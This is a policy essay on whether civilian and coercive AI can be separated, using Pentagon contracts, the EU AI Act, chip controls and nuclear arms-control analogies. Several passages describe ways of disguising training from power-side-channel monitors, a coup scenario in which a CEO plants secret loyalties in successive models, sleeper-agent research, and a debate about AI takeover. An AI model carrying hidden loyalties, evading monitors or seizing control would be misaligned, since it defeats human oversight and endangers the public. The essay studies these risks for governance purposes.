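OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and its weapons clause mostly refers to the human control that law or Pentagon policy already requires. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its models on cloud servers with its own safety software and had staff with security clearances monitor their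 use. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI's arrangement may give it a better view of how the military uses its models than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

The D.C. Circuit's reading leaves the defence secretary much discretion. If building restrictions into a product counts as manipulating it, software that blocks some requests, such as OpenAI's safety software, could count too. The Pentagon accepted that software from OpenAI, which had agreed to the Pentagon's clause.

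In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the programme from which the Maven Smart System grew. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir and others carried on the work. Google dropped its promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose on classified networks. Under the reported terms, the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operations.

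AI developers have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a military customer refused by one developer can go to another. If competing companies agreed to refuse a customer, they might break antitrust law. Governments coordinated the nuclear rules, but the largest government customer for AI wants the opposite rule in every contract.

### Europe's bans and the military exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches many of its rules to particular uses of AI, so the same model can be lawful in one system and unlawful in another. Article 5 lists practices that the Act bans outright. Several of them are coercive:

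- **Predicting crime from profiles.** Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.
- **Collecting faces.** Nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
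- **Social scoring.** Neither companies nor authorities may rate people by their behaviour or character if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting.
- **Live face recognition in public.** Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

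Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

The Act doesn't explicitly ban systems that rank people by their role in organising protests. The ban on social scoring might cover such a system if the police treated people disproportionately. A system that profiles people during criminal investigations can also be classed as "high-risk", which doesn't prohibit it but will require documentation, human oversight and other precautions once the rules apply.

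If an intelligence service ran the same system, the Act might not apply. Article 2 excludes AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as state agencies. It reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. It also applies to systems sold for both civilian and military purposes.

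The word "exclusively" therefore stops a developer from escaping the Act by finding one military customer, but a government can still run a separate copy of the model for its intelligence agencies. The government also makes the first judgement about whether a threat concerns national security or ordinary crime, and governments have often described protest movements as both.

The EU's AI Act sets limits for police and companies and leaves the armed forces to other law. The nuclear rules also leave out some military uses, such as submarine fuel and the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers. But all other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised never to build nuclear weapons, so for them the rules do forbid a military use.

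### A supplier with no inspector

Under nuclear safeguards, an international agency checks whether a state keeps its promise. Anthropic had no way to check its own government's promise, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and no independent body was responsible for checking that they complied with the contract. If a government agency had used Claude to search the records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

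Canada was in a similar position with India's CIRUS reactor, but it could end its nuclear cooperation without fear of punishment by India. Anthropic depended on its customer's government for contracts, security clearances and permission to do business with other defence suppliers. After the February orders, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. It estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect.

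Even with proof of a breach, Anthropic would have had few remedies. It could have sued or refused to supply the next model, but the installed copy would have kept working. Unlike a country that imports reactor fuel, the Pentagon would have needed to return to its supplier only for a better model, and by then it could have bought one from a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

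## Controlling and inspecting computing power in place of uranium

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or take back an installed copy. But a copy can't run without chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. Several researchers and public figures therefore want governments to track AI chips as they track uranium, and want an international agency to inspect the places that use the chips.

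### Chips as a controlled material

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are hard to make and largely determine what their owner can build. They cite analyses that found a correlation above 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. They want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but would rely mainly on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers.

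Under the plan, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any later transfers. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. When a chip became obsolete, someone would check that its owner had scrapped it. Most of these measures have parallels in the IAEA's accounts, inspections and seals.

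Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, because chips don't cling to pipes or go out with the waste. The IAEA's sampling formula gives an idea of the work involved. Suppose that a data centre has declared 100,000 chips but secretly sold 1,000 of them. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, inspectors would have to check

100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230 chips

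If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 2,300. They would also need a way to confirm each chip's identity, since the owner could replace the missing chips with older models.

A chip can also have built-in controls, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts this as a large advantage over uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several. A chip could estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known places. It could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the authority can produce. It could also block connections to chips outside an approved list, or block the training of models without permission. These features would make smuggled chips less useful, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect them to stop smuggling altogether. They would do little to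 separate civilian from coercive users within a country, since a location check can't distinguish a bank from an intelligence service in the same city.

The chip industry is unusually concentrated, which makes supply controls easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

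### The dispute over an IAEA for AI

By mid-2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both proposed an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since also pointed to the IAEA as an example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want an agency that would set safety standards, do technical research and check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds a non-proliferation treaty, which states would have reason to join to keep their access to the best chips, roughly as the 1968 nuclear treaty offered access to reactors.

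In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected early on that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is mostly software. The objection is a good one even if inspectors examine hardware, because traces in an enrichment plant can reveal what somebody did there months ago, but a chip that once trained a forbidden model looks like any other. Afina and Lewis preferred an agency like the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence but doesn't carry out inspections.

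Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, make a broader case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see three differences between the technologies:

- **Generality.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important political use is in weapons. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and most of its military uses are not weapons.
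- **Excludability.** Suppliers can keep enriched uranium and plutonium from a buyer. AI has no equivalent input, because ideas and trained models can spread without limit, and even tight controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China.
- **Graduated value.** Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters most is whether it has any. AI becomes more useful by degrees as it improves.

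The generality of computing power is hard to dispute, and it makes a refusal to supply chips more harmful to the country refused. A country without foreign reactors can burn gas for electricity, but one without advanced chips falls behind in medicine, banking and software as well as in war.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about excludability is weaker on the nuclear side than they suggest. Uranium ore is fairly common, and suppliers mainly restrict the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Pakistan and Iran built such plants anyway. Horowitz and Kahn concede that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. They expect this dominance to be temporary because Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up. For now, chips may be about as excludable as centrifuges, but trained models are less excludable.

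The value of chips rises gradually with their number, which makes inspection difficult in practice. The IAEA can plan its work around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb, but no number of chips marks a similar point. A hundred missing chips would probably do little harm, but inspectors would have no obvious number at which to raise the alarm. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a future "superintelligence" might give its first owner a lasting advantage like that of nuclear weapons, though they consider the idea unproven.

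Many writers in Hatz's review share these doubts and would combine functions from several institutions instead of copying one. Some also point out that no event has yet united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. One study in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

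### What a compute threshold measures

Some AI laws already use computing thresholds that resemble limits on uranium enrichment. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's and New York's laws on frontier models start at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. These laws impose duties on developers but do not forbid large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed size. It favours compute as the trigger because regulators can measure it objectively and act before a dangerous ability appears.

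A threshold of this kind measures the size of a training run, not how the model will be used. A run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model for hospitals or for an army, and would most likely produce one that both could use. Adapting a model for coercive use may also take far less compute than the threshold. The fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold. Running a finished model on intercepted messages takes no training compute.

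The threshold also loses its meaning with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / gᵗ after t years. After three years of threefold gains that is

10²⁶ / 3³ = 10²⁶ / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and with sixfold gains it is

10²⁶ / 6³ = 10²⁶ / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP

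The table also gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in 90 days, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Years from now | Compute, threefold gains | Chips | Compute, sixfold gains | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

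At either rate, a model as capable as one that reaches the American threshold today would fall below the European threshold too within three years. It would also need a far smaller building. The two rates are only illustrations, but newer, faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute used to train the leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones, while missing smaller models that are as capable as the exceptional ones were.

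The line for uranium does not move in this way. Better centrifuges make enrichment cheaper, but uranium enriched to 4 per cent still cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Although scientists dispute whether 20 per cent is the right legal limit, the physical properties of uranium at any given enrichment have not changed since 1954.

Regulators can revise a compute threshold, and the European Commission may do so without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less compute than before. This would keep the threshold tied to ability, but regulators would have to monitor more and more organisations. If a regulator followed the sixfold reductions down to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, it would have to monitor every organisation with 150 good chips, including many universities.

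### What export rules reveal about a buyer

The United States has required licences since October 2022 for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules define those chips mainly by their performance, so they apply whether the buyer is a hospital or an army. Other rules restrict sales to military users and blacklisted companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would judge applications to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and an assurance that the chips would not go to military users.

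Such checks can establish who a buyer is, who owns it and where it says the chips will go, so they can keep chips from a known weapons laboratory. They are much worse at separating civilian from coercive uses, because a cloud company with no military ties can rent its chips to the armed forces by the hour, and a telephone company can search its customers' messages on behalf of the police. A buyer may also lie. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a firm in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China. They want more officers to inspect buyers' premises, which would detect missing chips but not show what the remaining ones were computing.

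A nuclear exporter can rely on IAEA safeguards to cover a reactor and its fuel after the sale, but no international agency tracks chips after they are sold. A government that wants to be sure of keeping chips from a foreign army therefore has to refuse to sell them to anyone in that country, including hospitals and banks.

Horowitz and Kahn think such a refusal at best delays the excluded country, because it gives that country a reason to develop substitutes. An army also needs the newest chips less if open-weight models are good enough for intelligence work, logistics and autonomous weapons.

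### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Counting chips doesn't show how their owners use them, so a treaty on military AI would need inspectors who could check that use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why states accept such inspectors for some technologies and refuse them for others. They point to distinguishability, which affects how much inspectors have to see, and integration, which affects how much else they learn. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose a violation without revealing so much that it weakens the inspected state.

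The two political scientists listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in modern times, and checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They used case studies to rate each technology as high or low on both properties. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies gave 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Prediction for arms control | Episodes | What happened |
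|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | Best prospects | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | The superpowers limited missiles and banned nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
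| Easy to distinguish, integrated | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Limits in many cases, often checked only by national intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish, integrated | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

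The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Because missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch pads, it asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets were easy to tell apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

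By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, while the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would disclose too much about American satellites. Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, so technology was probably not the only reason the talks failed.

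Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish on all four attributes, from the appearance of the plants to the speed of conversion. American intelligence wrote in 1963 that a plutonium programme for weapons was "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program" in its early stages. The separation of civilian from military nuclear work therefore cannot depend on the two being easy to tell apart, and Vaynman and Volpe instead credit the technology's niche role. Because of that role, an inspector in an enrichment plant learns a good deal about centrifuges but almost nothing about the host country's tanks, ships or radar.

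West Germany's objections during the treaty negotiations fit this explanation. In 1967 its officials told the Americans they feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets from the German nuclear industry. In the records that Vaynman and Volpe cite, the officials mentioned no danger to other military secrets. They also saw a benefit in inspections, since the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

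Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspectors' data could help an attacker choose nuclear targets, as Iran fears. They claim only that such data would be of little use against a country's other forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement would expose too many secrets. Whatever distinguishes a military AI system from a civilian one is likely to lie in its code, so inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. The same code may support many other weapons and commercial products, and governments will fear giving away the secrets of all of them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit the technology.

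This forecast is based on a theory, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. The ratings involve judgement, some categories contain few episodes, and the two authors claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. They nevertheless write that these information problems will "doom" cooperation on AI, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

Still, the Pentagon's conduct makes the forecast plausible. If an American supplier with a Top Secret clearance couldn't read the department's requests to Claude, foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get more access.

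Even inspectors with unlimited access might not be able to tell civilian uses from coercive ones. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German factories to separate general machinery from machinery built specially for war. Many machines could serve both purposes, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work.

Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They left both out of their main test because neither is a weapon in itself, and said that including such technologies would have overstated the support for their theory.

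### Visible data centres and the demand for "filterability"

Supporters of inspection reply that an agreement need not cover every use of AI, and Hatz describes two such replies. Baker argues that states could make verification no harder than what they have handled before if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and proposes making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. His idea would help most with specialised military systems, because a general-purpose model has no separate civilian version to mark.

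*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a narrower agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. Neither side would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of the other's progress. Daley thinks this is feasible in principle because a large run is visible, since it needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and extensive cooling equipment.

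*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most unconcealed data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, but can't rule out an actively concealed one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000. At the rate assumed in the table above, 10,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and 100,000 would perform 3 × 10²⁶. A hidden data centre in this range could therefore exceed the European threshold and, if large enough, the American one. Hendrycks and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that satellite pictures would easily reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors who saw only declared chips could miss a hidden data centre, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991 while inspecting only declared sites.

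A declared data centre raises the opposite problem, because monitors may learn too much. To check the size of a run, they might ask how many chips the centre has, how they are connected and when they are busy. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government afraid of spying restricts what monitors can see, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic critics in rival countries then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse by extracting more information from the same records, including those that monitors stored years earlier.

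He calls his remedy filterability. Monitoring equipment should report whether a run complies and use technical means to keep everything else out of the report. The inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. One possible tool is a chip that uses cryptography to attest how much work it has done without disclosing the details. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another, a gateway that would record an AI cluster's traffic so that others could check it later. That design does not deal with undeclared chips.

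Daley admits that nobody has shown that filterability works against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. Daley wants governments and companies to start joint tests before they negotiate, as scientists did for the ban on nuclear testing, but that work took two decades and he thinks there is less time for AI. Better instruments would not remove political disagreements over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

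Monitoring computing power works much better for enforcing a rule about the size of a computation than a rule about its purpose. A device can report the total number of operations without revealing what they were for. To find out whether a government is searching for dissidents, a monitor would have to examine the government's instructions and data, which the government wants to hide.

### Telling one kind of AI work from another

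Experiments on individual chips have produced good results on the simpler question of whether a chip is training a model or only running one. Each training step ends with a weight update, which inference does not involve. The update depends mainly on memory speed, so the chip briefly draws less current.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. A program trained on these recordings sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari had reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips' own sensors. An inspector can own the probe, which avoids relying on sensor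 readings that an operator who controls the software can falsify.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest one, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, and adding a rule to look for the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The two researchers acknowledge that an operator could invent better disguises.

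Another approach is to check a chip's activity against the work its operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or running a model, and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything else. The recordings included no training, yet the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of tests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

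Inspectors similarly compare a nuclear plant with its declared design, and both methods depend on a sound original record. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recordings, the monitor gave constant alarms, so an inspector would know that something was wrong. But the monitor could miss later training, with no sign of failure, when the recordings themselves contained training.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of what the leading models have. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, and someone would have to install and guard all the probes. Inspectors also couldn't rely on a job's size to identify training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)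 rates that method low in feasibility between states, because a government that controls a whole data centre can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

If these problems are solved, such monitors could help enforce a limit on training. They would not identify coercive work, which mostly consists of running a finished model. Ranking complaints and ranking dissidents would both appear in the recordings as inference.

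## What inseparability means for containing power derived from AI

If neither monitors nor developers can reliably separate civilian from coercive work, AI looks much harder to contain than nuclear technology. The argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear power could spread without spreading bombs because governments could keep the two apart.
2. Governments cannot keep the civilian uses of AI apart from its coercive uses.
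3. Whoever leads in civilian AI therefore also gains the means of coercion.
4. Limiting those means therefore costs civilian benefit.

Dasdan writes that "stopping military AI requires stopping economic AI", which he thinks would be suicidal for a country's productivity.

### Where the argument holds

The claim about nuclear power is true of most countries, but governments had to enforce the separation with inspectors, supply rules and threats, and many countries had little wish for a bomb. The separation kept most governments from getting nuclear weapons but left existing arsenals in place. A perfect method of separating civilian from coercive AI could have the same result, with banks and hospitals using the harmless version while the strongest governments kept the coercive one. It would limit how many governments had coercive AI without restricting how they used it.

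The claim that AI's civilian and coercive uses cannot be separated is too strong for missile seekers and recipes for pathogens, but it is nearly true for hacking, persuasion, planning and the analysis of people, which matter more to anyone who wants to control a population.

Even so, a lead in civilian AI gives its owner coercive power only if the owner already has the other means of coercion. A company with the best model still has no police officers, whereas a security service that already has cameras, registers and prisons can gain a great deal from a model that is six months old. A lead may also be short-lived. Dasdan himself points out that rivals can copy, steal or rediscover an advance, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that caught up with the leading reasoning models in early 2025 despite having fewer resources.

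The last step, about civilian benefit, is the weakest. Limiting models or chips does harm civilian users to some extent, but they may lose nothing if the limit is on something else that coercion needs. If a parliament forbids the police to buy location records without a warrant, the telephone company's complaints system works as before. The police may catch fewer criminals, which is a real drawback, but it isn't the economic suicide that Dasdan predicts.

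The problem with such limits is that the government they bind also writes and enforces them. Foreign suppliers and inspectors could restrain Taiwan's nuclear programme. With AI, more of the restraint has to come from a country's own courts, legislators and officials.

### A state ahead of its rivals

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country or company with a temporary lead could use slower methods, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its influence to write national and international rules in its favour.

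The United States had a lead of this kind from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not stop the Soviet programme. It had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant another war. A lead in AI might be easier to use, because a government could sabotage a rival's laboratories through their computers without openly attacking anyone. But the rival could strike back at data centres. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest that credible threats of retaliation could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, but nobody has tested this prediction or the one about sabotage.

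More immediately, the state leading in AI can't reassure other states. Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear programme, can let inspectors measure its plutonium, even if the accounts are imperfect. A country that builds the best AI for its factories and hospitals has nothing similar to show its neighbours, so they have reason to treat a civilian lead as a military one. Dasdan expects economic and military competition to reinforce each other for this reason. A rival might race to catch up even if the leader had no hostile plans.

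### A firm that owns a leading model

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could seize a country by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

A company's leaders have no army, so they would have to gain control of somebody else's. The report describes how they might do this with secret loyalties. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models build the same loyalty into their successors. Customers test the models and don't detect the loyalty. Eventually the army installs the models in its drones and communications, and they stop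 obeying the generals when the chief executive orders them to.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a certain signal appears. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiments show that a model can conceal something from its testers, but not that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of models or that such a system could organise a coup unnoticed. The Pentagon's lawyers raised a milder version of this fear in their argument about a "poisoned" update to Claude.

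A company could also keep its strongest model to itself and use it to hack into the state's military robots. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors. No project has such a lead at present, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI have scored similarly in British tests of hacking skill. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to widen if AI becomes better than people at AI research, because the leading project could then improve its models much faster than the others.

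Until then, a company remains vulnerable to its own government, as Anthropic learned when the Pentagon designated it a risk. A company's leaders could probably gain power more easily by making themselves indispensable to officials than by overthrowing them.

### An official who controls a government's systems

A head of state already commands police and soldiers, and can lawfully buy AI for them. Separating civilian from coercive AI would not limit this power, because the government would be an authorised user of coercive AI.

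Rulers have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, clerks to process paperwork and workers to turn up. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence by letting a ruler replace these people with systems that obey only him. He would not need to automate the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other units from intervening.

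Commanders might automate quickly even if no one is plotting to seize power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that officers who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines will conclude they should replace the humans, and that refusing may look irresponsible. A later ruler could then inherit an army with few people in it.

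Forethought, the research organisation that published the coups report, explains in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* why others may not notice the danger in time. Government contracts often require the supplier to keep no record of requests, so it can't check what officials do. Legislators often lack access and expertise, and much of the work is secret. A recent executive order also gives parts of the US government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

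A coup with robots still requires several changes that have not happened, including an army giving AI control of most of its weapons. A government could abuse AI much sooner by using it to search tax returns, messages and travel records for offences by its opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful. Prosecutors have never had the staff to examine everyone this closely, but a model could read the records cheaply.

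### Replies to the coups report

In response to the paper's summary on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, one reader raised the possibility, without predicting it, that leaders who believed it might put their own allies in charge of AI companies or race faster against China. Another replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate in preventing any coup. That is sensible advice, but a president who controls those appointments may not expect to lose.

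Even if a country gives control of its AI to a few trusted people, a hacker could impersonate one of them or secretly alter the training code. Limiting the number of people in charge therefore doesn't limit the number who might take control of the AI, unless security is very good.

The longest exchange concerned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. The paper had argued that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader replied that a coup might then be welcome, since it would end the competition that makes AI takeover likely. If an AI takeover destroyed all the value of the future and a human takeover destroyed 10 per cent, a coup that removed the risk of AI takeover would be the lesser evil whenever that risk was above 10 per cent.

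The answer to this was that a plotter makes AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose him, so he can't rely on them to supervise his AI systems and has to trust the systems instead. Suppose that the risk of AI takeover is 20 per cent without a coup and r with one. The expected loss with a coup is then

r + 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.9r

which is smaller than 0.2 only if r is below about 11 per cent. The coup would have to cut the risk nearly in half to be the lesser evil, and a man who has just handed his army to unsupervised machines is unlikely to achieve that. The figures are only illustrations, and the defenders of the report accepted that some measures against coups could increase the risk of AI takeover, so each needs checking separately.

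One reader was more concerned about people in other countries. If a government controls an overwhelmingly powerful AI system and there is no coup, its own citizens may still have some say over the system, but people in other countries have none.

### Why the Article IV bargain is hard to copy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to forgo nuclear weapons. A supplier could deliver a reactor and its fuel without delivering a bomb, inspectors could check that the buyer kept its promise, and the buyer had to come back for more fuel.

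A supplier that hands over a model's weights also hands over its coercive abilities, and the buyer needs nothing more from the supplier to keep using them. It is also unclear which uses the buyer would renounce. Few governments would promise not to use AI for military purposes, because that would rule out using it for army payrolls and hospital ships. A promise not to use AI to persecute dissidents would be more reasonable, but inspectors could hardly check it.

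The supplier could keep the weights and sell access over the internet, which would preserve its leverage. The buyer would then send its medical and tax records to a foreign company and risk losing the service in a political dispute. Countries that import reactor fuel face a similar risk, and the IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan is meant to reduce it. But a reserve of AI would have to be a copy of the weights, which would never run out and would work as well for the police as for the hospitals.

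O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" but has different terms. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits broadly and jointly restrict supplies of essential inputs, such as chips, to countries outside the group. Because members would promise to regulate development instead of giving up military uses, other governments could check whether they complied. But a member could keep its promises and still use AI against its own citizens.

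The plan also favours the countries that already make the chips and models. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946 that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's lead. The 1968 treaty was unequal too, but most of its members gave up a weapon they did not have and could do without. A country would lose far more by giving up advanced AI.

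### Five ways to limit coercive power

The remaining options all accept that the same model will serve both purposes.

| Option | How it works | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap capability for everyone | A treaty forbids models above an agreed level, whatever their purpose | Civilian users lose the benefits of stronger models | Existing models stay in use, and developers need less computing each year to match them |
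| Regulate acts | Governments punish attacks and abuses, not the possession of a model | Somebody suffers the harm first | The harm may stay secret, or the offender may be too powerful to punish |
| Control data, sensors, weapons and legal authority | The user has a model but lacks something else that coercion needs | Slower policing, intelligence work and defence | Governments have to restrain themselves, and hackers need few of these things |
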